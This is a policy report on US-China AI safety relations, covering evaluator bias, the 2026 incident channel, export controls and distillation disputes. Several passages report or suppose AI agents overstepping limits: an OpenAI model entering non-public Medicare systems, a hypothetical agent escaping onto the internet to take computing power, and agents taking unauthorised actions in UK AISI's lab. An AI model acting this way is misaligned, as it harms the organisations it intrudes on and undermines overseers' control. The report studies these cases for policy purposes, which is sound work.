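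A simplified example shows how much the rankings can differ. Suppose Company A publishes everything, and its model can carry out 80% of the attacks in a test but refuses 95% of requests to do so. Company B publishes nothing, and its model can carry out 20% and refuses half. A ranks worse on dangerous ability but better on disclosure. A also ranks better on a combined measure that multiplies ability by the share of requests the model accepts, which gives a risk of 4% for A and 10% for B. If A then released its weights and users removed the safeguards, its risk would rise to 80%, and B would look much safer.

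That last step matters most when comparing China's leading models, which are mostly open-weight, with America's, which are mostly closed. A ranking that scores models as their developers offer them will favour the closed ones, while one that ignores safeguards will make a strong closed model look as dangerous as an equally strong open one.

### Do national evaluators favour their own country's models?

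There is good reason to ask this about CAISI, which a Chinese developer would be unlikely to choose as an examiner. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's new name, the center's mandate includes assessing the systems of "adversary" countries, looking for "malign foreign influence" in those systems, and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

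The direction of any bias is less obvious. An American official might want Chinese models to score low, to reassure the public about the AI race, or to score high on hacking tests, so that companies see them as dangerous and stop using them. The best check is to compare CAISI's scores with those from other testers for the same models on the same benchmark.

| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
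|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% (best of three attempts) | 38.1% |
| CAISI with UK AISI | 24% | – | – |
| Japan AISI | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| Z.ai | – | 54.4% | – |

CAISI and Japan AISI gave GLM-5.2 almost the same score. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 higher than the model's developer did, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts, whereas Japan AISI made one attempt at each task. Both institutes scored GLM-5.3 above Opus 4.8, an American model. CAISI's score for Opus 4.8 is five or six points higher than Japan AISI's, which is not unusual when two institutes use their own software.

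Estimates of the time gap also roughly agree. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a model released four months earlier. Barry's study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. None of this evidence comes from a neutral country, since Britain and Japan are American allies and Epoch is American. But Z.ai's own figures also put its model well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks.

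CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower without it. For both models, it first reproduced some of the developer's own results to make sure it had set the model up properly.

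The choice of tests is a more serious problem than the scores. Chinese models tend to do worst on private benchmarks, and CAISI wrote one of these, PortBench, itself. CAISI's explanation is that models may have seen leaked public questions in training but can't have seen private ones. PortBench may also just happen to suit American models, and nobody outside CAISI can check. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a mostly private set of reasoning puzzles from the non-governmental ARC Prize Foundation, scoring 46% against 63% for Opus 4.6. That makes CAISI's explanation more likely, but these are only two tests. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which DeepSeek is not known to have done.

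To measure the most that each model could do, CAISI switched off the filters that American companies put around their models. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public cannot use the American models in that form. A hacker may get more help from a downloaded GLM-5.2 than from the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic sells, even though GLM-5.2 is the weaker model. In the safeguard tests, CAISI compared American models with their filters on against Chinese weights running on CAISI's servers, and acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. This comparison is reasonable for assessing the risk from a criminal with a downloaded copy, but it is unfair as a judgment on how carefully Z.ai runs its chatbot.

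On this evidence, CAISI's numbers are mostly sound. National interest is more likely to influence the headlines drawn from them, because the same results can support both "Chinese models are months behind" and "Chinese models are dangerously unprotected". Chinese evaluators deserve the same scrutiny but are harder to check, because the CAC publishes none of its test results and few institutes outside China have repeated the Shanghai laboratory's tests.

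### What a neutral comparison would need

Japan AISI's first test of GLM-5.3 shows that a comparison between models can be badly wrong even when the evaluator isn't biased. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below the older GLM-5.2. An evaluator who expected little of Chinese models might have accepted this score. Japan AISI read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mainly affecting whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34.

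日本時事新聞 reports that Japan AISI could not tell which of the three settings had caused the difference. The institute retested only the two Chinese models, so its figure for Opus 4.8 came from the earlier round. Opus 4.8 may therefore have had less help than GLM-5.3, and the gap between them could be smaller than it appears.

So evaluators would have to put equal effort into getting the best out of every model, and let each developer check the set-up before the final run. The Network's guidance already covers most of this. A comparison between rival countries needs some further rules:

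- Each side contributes part of the test and sees the other side's questions only afterwards, or never if they are dangerous.
- Evaluators run every model twice, once as its developer offers it to the public and once with as many safeguards removed as a determined user could remove.
- They fix the benchmarks, the number of attempts and the spending limit in advance, and publish the results whichever country they favour.
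- Both sides can inspect the logs, or a third party they both accept can do it for them.

The second rule would settle much of the argument about open and closed models, since readers could see how much protection each developer's safeguards add and how much remains after someone downloads the model. It is also the hardest to carry out, because American companies would have to give a foreign or international team access to versions without filters. So far they have given such access only to their own government and a few trusted testers.

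Singapore's institute is the most plausible organiser because it has worked with both CAISI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and has no domestic frontier developer to protect. It could begin by testing released models on harmless tasks, such as the data-leak tests it ran with South Korea, so nobody would need to share an unprotected model or a dangerous question.

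## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither government has published the details needed to judge whether the channel can work. They have not agreed to test each other's models or to do safety research together.

### Talks under President Biden

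In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The two sides described the agreement differently, as Huang, Kardon and Sheehan pointed out in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese statement only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation, including drug control.

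Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI, advised Washington to begin by exchanging best practices, because each country's own regulations would do more than a treaty to change how companies build models. He also warned that China's internet regulator and science ministry were both trying to lead the country's international work on AI and had different concerns.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

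The presidents made more progress on a narrower subject in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was probably easy to make, since neither side had an obvious reason to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. It includes no inspections and doesn't cover AI that could influence the decision, such as software a commander uses to determine whether a missile attack has begun.

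### How the 2026 agreement came about

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping technology from China. She says they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

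If Lee is right, China had a selfish reason to want a safety protocol, which makes its interest more believable. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington should at least consider letting China share in defensive uses of such models. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the presidents discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it.

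In early September, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI during Trump's second term, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. The news site 华侨网 carried the report along with a Chinese spokeswoman's comment that the two sides were in contact about AI.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), says the two sides had candid and constructive exchanges during economic and trade consultations.

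Bessent and He are economic officials who also prepare the presidents' summits, so AI gets the presidents' attention. But this also means that a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could disrupt the AI talks. Neither man's office tests AI models. CAISI, which tests them for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department.

### One agreement, two texts

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, each government issued its own statement. The White House published its statement as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both statements.

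| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text does not use the term, though the two governments probably mean the same technology. Most researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and no incident so far has involved a system like that. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could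 therefore argue that an ordinary hacking agent didn't count. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, but neither text contains one.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News reported. They have not explained which communication line they would use if an AI incident involved a military system.

The two sides' later statements differ more than the texts do. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

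On September 28, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was ready to continue the dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel seven months earlier, so it is unlikely to want the UN's role on the agenda.

The best public guide to what China wanted from the November exchange is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. It reports that, according to a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, time was very short in September, so the two countries would leave specific problems until November. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also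 calls for more countries to have a say. The commentary is not a negotiating position, but it raises the right questions about reporting, and an American official could ask them too.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI. Guardrails consistent with both statements would have to be very light, perhaps no more than the incident channel.

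Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include AI.

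The most specific claim about Shenzhen came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. But Bessent said both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not act on its own in "major military actions". The first rule would prohibit a drone from choosing its own target in a border skirmish, but the second might not.

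Bessent's account also comes from a television interview, which is weaker evidence than a text that both governments have published. It is unclear whether China has confirmed the account, and until it does, the agreement is best treated as the American side's version of a conversation.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On October 8, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. Beijing Daily reported that the spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, without naming them. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption with Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin still described the exchange as set for November. Officials may have postponed it or met without an announcement.

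Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they are expected to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The report does not mention any plans for AI.

### What an incident channel needs

Agreeing to open a channel leaves most of the work undone. The table lists what the two governments would have to settle before an alert could be of much use.

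| Part | What the governments must decide | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Which office on each side answers at any hour | The alert waits in an embassy inbox over a weekend |
| Severity levels | How to grade an incident by its harm and whether it is still going on | One side's "minor" is the other's "grave" |
| Threshold | Which grades each side must report | Officials report everything or nothing |
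| Authentication | How the receiver knows that an alert is genuine | A hacker, or an AI agent, sends a false one |
| Reply time | How soon the receiver must acknowledge the alert and answer | The sender takes a delay for hostility |
| Protection of secrets | What an alert leaves out, and how the receiver may use the rest | Lawyers and intelligence officers block the alert |

None of these details is public. EconoTimes found nothing in the official statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments do not appear to have said anything about authentication or secrets. They may have settled some of this privately, and they would have good reason to keep the authentication method secret. But companies would need to know the severity levels and thresholds to report incidents in time.

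The hardest part is probably setting the threshold for reporting. AI agents probe and break into systems often enough that a duty to report every case would make the serious ones hard to spot. If the governments reported only disasters, the channel might go unused for years, and its first real alert would go to people who had never handled one. A sensible compromise would be to send minor incidents in a monthly list and keep urgent alerts for incidents that are still spreading or that affect hospitals, power, finance or the military. The monthly list would also give the staff practice in using the channel.

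Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks both countries could easily set up an alert system, but notes that the plan doesn't involve companies either. An American developer will usually know that its agent has escaped before any official does, so the channel's speed is limited by the rules for reporting incidents to the government. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and they report to the state, not to the Treasury.

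### A hypothetical case

An AI agent being tested by an American company could find a way onto the internet and enter a Chinese logistics company's servers in search of more computing power. In a similar incident in June 2026, an OpenAI model in training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. As an American ally, Australia could easily believe that this was an accident, but Chinese officials would have more reason to doubt that explanation if it happened to a Chinese company.

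The Chinese company's engineers see an intruder and trace it to American servers. They can't tell from the traffic whether the cause is an accident, a criminal or an intelligence operation. Meanwhile, the American developer notices the escape, stops the agent and calls the American contact point, which sends an alert.

A useful alert would give the time of the escape, the addresses the agent used, the traces it leaves, whether it has stopped, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. It would leave out the model's weights and how the agent escaped, since the same method might work on other systems. The Chinese contact point would acknowledge the alert, have the engineers compare the traces, and report whether the intrusion had ended. It would not need to reveal what was on the servers.

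How much the alert reassures Chinese officials depends on how often they think the United States would send a false one. Suppose they initially see a 20% chance that the intrusion is an accident and an 80% chance that it is an attack. If they believe the United States would send an alert after 90% of accidents, but also after 10% of attacks as a cover story, an alert raises the probability of an accident from 20% to about 69%. If they think it would send a false alert after half of its attacks, the probability rises only to 31%. Details that the Chinese engineers can check themselves therefore matter more than reassuring words.

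If no alert arrives, that is also evidence. Under the first set of assumptions, it lowers the probability of an accident from 20% to about 3%. The developer may not have noticed the escape yet, but officials who expect an alert could take its absence as a sign of guilt. If companies are slow to report escapes, the channel could therefore make a crisis worse than having no channel. To prevent this, either side should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as to admit accidents.

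The case is harder if the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Moonshot, for example, could explain how its model usually behaves, but it would have no logs of the attack and no way to stop it. The Chinese government might not know who was responsible either. The channel is much better suited to accidents with closed models, but most of China's leading models are open-weight.

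### Is it like the Cold War hotline?

Berkowitz notes that some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate carefully and think before replying. The two countries' leaders used the hotline during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their forces were doing.

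The comparison supports the basic idea, since two rivals who did not trust each other still found it worth keeping a line of communication open. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar point to Lim and Kok about AI, arguing that the channel requires both sides to recognise their shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first.

A less famous Cold War agreement, from 1971, is a closer match. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The September 2026 texts create a line but don't specify when either country must use it. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and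 a common understanding of how to respond. Either could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The channel is also harder to run for AI than for nuclear weapons, because companies own most of the advanced models, whereas governments owned the warheads and knew where they were. An AI agent can also sit in a network for weeks without being noticed, unlike a nuclear explosion. Even after someone finds the agent, working out who sent it may take longer than the crisis lasts.

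The record of direct lines between the United States and China is more worrying. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to the United States, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. This is close to the hypothetical case above, because the country that had caused the harm was trying to explain it and the other country would not take the call. China suspended defence contacts again in August 2022. Kardon, writing in the article by Huang and colleagues, calls it a "heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis. He thinks Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure and later offers to restore it as a concession.

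An AI channel might still work despite those failures. Leaders and generals may refuse a call because answering it has political meaning, especially when their own citizens are angry. A written technical alert between two duty offices carries less of that meaning, and the receiver can use the information without replying. For example, an engineer can block the addresses listed in an alert even if the two presidents are not speaking. The channel would therefore probably be more reliable if technical staff ran it and leaders had a separate line. Regular drills would also help by revealing a failure to answer before a crisis.

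But a government can still order a technical office to stop answering. If China suspended the channel during a dispute over Taiwan, for example, the channel would be closed when the risk of misreading an AI incident was highest. A promise to keep it open during disputes would therefore be more useful than better equipment, but neither government has announced one.

### Do the agreements require joint research or testing?

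The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel. They do not require either country to share a model, run a joint test, fund research or accept the other's results. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

Bessent's plan to exchange best practices on testing comes closest to technical cooperation. If it goes ahead, each side could explain how it tests a model before release. That would be an exchange of findings, and would become technical cooperation only if the two sides agreed on a common method or applied their methods to the same model. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

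Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be more ambitious than the channel, which operates only after something has gone wrong. It would also be difficult for both governments, because Trump opposes strong regulation and China's filing rules do not clearly require tests for severe risks. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try cooperation first because the federal government might move slowly. California has its own safety law and many of the leading developers, but it can't speak for the United States or order CAISI to test anything.

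The incident channel could still lead to joint technical work. To agree on severity levels, the two sides would need to compare real incidents and decide how dangerous each one was. Their experts could begin with public cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face, without sharing secrets. If the two sides graded the same incident differently, they would have to explain why, as the Network's institutes did when they got different scores for the same model.

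## How do export controls, sanctions and mutual suspicion affect joint work?

The American and Chinese governments kept adding restrictions on each other's AI sectors while they negotiated the incident channel. These restrictions rarely stop researchers from talking or reading each other's papers, but they do much more to limit access to unreleased models, private test material and computing power, all of which joint testing may need. American and Chinese institutes had no known joint tests that could be interrupted, and the best-documented interruption to safety testing in 2026 affected Britain, an American ally.

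### Laboratories on the Entity List

American suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Z.ai, which the department added in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu.

A listing does not prohibit contact. The export rules generally do not cover published research or openly available software, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with someone from BAAI, and both can use the same public benchmark. Americans can also download a listed company's models, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

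Joint work becomes difficult when it involves unpublished material. If an American institute wanted BAAI to run the institute's private set of hacking tasks, it would first have to find out whether the software needed an export licence, and officials often presume they will refuse one. There seems to be no public record of the Entity List stopping a safety project. The list may have had a larger effect by discouraging people from proposing projects, because the legal advice would have cost too much.

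### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, a conference's mistake about sanctions briefly threatened to exclude many more Chinese researchers. On March 23 the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that the Network met alongside in 2025, published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations. The database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The handbook indicated that neither the listed organisations nor their collaborators could take part, so one author's employer might have made a joint safety paper ineligible.

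Earlier rules excluded only organisations on the US Treasury's much narrower list of Specially Designated Nationals, which Reuters reporter Baptista says is often aimed at militants and drug traffickers.

Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott of NeurIPS. On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped accepting applications to fund trips to the conference (*Statement*, 2026). It also stopped counting this year's NeurIPS papers as representative achievements when scientists apply for its project money. The conference reversed its policy later that day. NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologises, and describes the corrected policy as consistent with those of other international conferences.

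The rule lasted four days, but the Chinese association does not appear to have withdrawn its response. Scientists can still attend using other funding. This year's organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a chair for the evaluations and datasets track from the Chinese company Ant Group. Attendance at the conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, will be better evidence of the lasting damage.

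### Visas and research money

A 2020 presidential proclamation allows the United States to refuse entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it believes support China's military. The proclamation does not stop them from working with Americans remotely. NeurIPS has satellite events in Atlanta and Paris this year, so a scientist who cannot get an American visa could still present in Paris. Nobody appears to have counted how many safety researchers have missed meetings because of visas.

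American and Chinese researchers can contact each other more easily than they can get government funding for joint work. When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement therefore offers no obvious framework for a joint safety project. Private donors could provide some of the missing money, though China's rules on foreign charities make that difficult.

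### Chips and rented computing power

US export controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but these companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

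According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 comes to about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

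Most safety tests need far less than that. Japan AISI's hacking test of GLM-5.3, for example, cost less than $700. But the threshold appears to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a small safety company could lose access because of what larger customers rent. The rule would do more harm to experiments that train large models from scratch, such as tests of how well data filtering works. A developer short of chips may also prefer to use them to train its next product rather than for safety research. These effects are plausible, but the rule is less than three weeks old, and no safety project is known to have stopped because of it.

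Some of China's chip shortage is its own choice. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China could buy the H200 chip under licence but had ordered few, AsiaOne reported. Lizzi C. Lee explained in the DigiChina forum that Beijing had delayed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether buying would make China more dependent on American technology.

The November rule also removed a possible obstacle to cooperation by eliminating the export category that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for the weights of certain AI models. American companies still may not be able to share their models abroad, because the Commerce Department can restrict a particular model by sending its developer a letter, as it did in June.

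### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It appeals to developers because they need a lot of high-quality training data, which a strong model can produce automatically, as Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee in April. American companies distil their own models, but the dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

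Toner's testimony summarises the most detailed company report, in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The company says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training another model to reason.

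On September 8, three US agencies made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies list the American models that several of the companies allegedly used, and say the companies hid their traffic, for instance through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

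The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a group of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. These dates are wrong as written, because R1 came out in January 2025 and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was public before August 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later versions of V3.

Large-scale distillation probably did happen, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported detecting it. The agencies' claim that it is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to establish, because account records can show how much data a company took but not how much that data improved its models.

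China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, arguing that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In its summary of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Neither argument is a response to Anthropic's specific evidence about accounts and payments.

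### Why defences against distillation can shut out evaluators

The three agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for other unusual patterns. An independent evaluator's account may look the same, because evaluators send a model thousands of similar questions in a short time and often ask it to show its reasoning. A Chinese evaluator may also need a proxy to reach a model that its developer does not offer in China.

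If a company blocks an evaluator's account, the evaluator can see the problem. But NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which could corrupt a test without the evaluator noticing if the company mistakes the evaluator for a distiller. Suppose a model can answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the company spoils one answer in ten. The score falls to about 72%. The standard error is little more than one percentage point, so the evaluator would confidently report a weakness that ordinary users never encounter. On a test of hacking ability, the same defence would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

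Evaluators can avoid receiving altered answers by registering their accounts with the developer. This is much easier for an institute the developer already trusts than for Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has tested foreign models and is in the same country as the accused companies. No evaluator is publicly known to have received altered answers, but an evaluator might not be able to tell if it had.

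China's Ministry of Commerce also objected to American companies' "broad geographic restrictions", according to a translation of its statement *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry was defending commercial access, but the same restrictions make it harder for Chinese scientists to check American companies' safety claims.

### Allied testers lost access too

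The United States has also restricted its allies' access. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that the controls also kept out foreign safety institutes. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The main concern seems to have been the models' hacking ability, not distillation.

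In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, although it had given access to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason. Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

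In October the administration dropped its request that developers withhold new models from UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister had confirmed the institute would keep its early access.

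The interruption was short and incomplete, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release around the same time. But it exposed a weakness in the closest partnership in the field. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill. That goodwill also depends on what Washington asks of the companies. Shutting out British testers also deprives American developers of findings like those from August, when UK AISI's staff caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the institute's laboratory.

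American testing may also become more secretive. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system that gives the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it, and NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new system would connect to CAISI's evaluations. If security agencies do most of the testing, foreign institutes will probably see fewer of the results.

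### China's barriers

China also limits exchange, including travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Contact continued elsewhere, including at the 2026 meetings in Singapore and Seoul. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not contribute to the Singapore Consensus, though nobody has shown that travel limits were the reason.

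Data rules can limit which logs researchers share. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" or large amounts of personal information abroad. In March 2024 regulators exempted data from academic cooperation that contains no important data or personal information. Logs from a maths benchmark should qualify, but those from a test involving a real power grid or users' private conversations might not. If a Chinese institute cannot send the logs, its foreign partner may be unable to work out why their scores differ. The American and Singaporean institutes solved that problem by sharing logs.

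China's rules on software vulnerabilities are a more serious obstacle to joint hacking tests. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

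If an AI agent in a joint test discovered an unknown flaw in a Chinese company's router, the Chinese team could tell the manufacturer but not its American partners. The manufacturer would then have to tell the ministry, so Chinese officials could know about the flaw before most users had a fix, and an American institute would have good reason to worry. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but American companies have no general duty to report every flaw to the government. Partners can avoid most of this problem by testing models only on flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench does.

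Limited disclosure also hinders joint work. Chinese regulators and developers publish so little about their tests that a foreign institute sharing its findings would often have nothing to compare them with, and would find it harder to justify sharing more.

### Pressure on third countries, and Singapore's position

In April 2026, the State Department sent a cable telling US diplomats around the world to raise concerns about "extraction and distillation of US AI models" with foreign governments, according to Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). A government that hears this warning may hesitate to fund a project with one of the accused companies, even if the cable did not ask anyone to end research with China.

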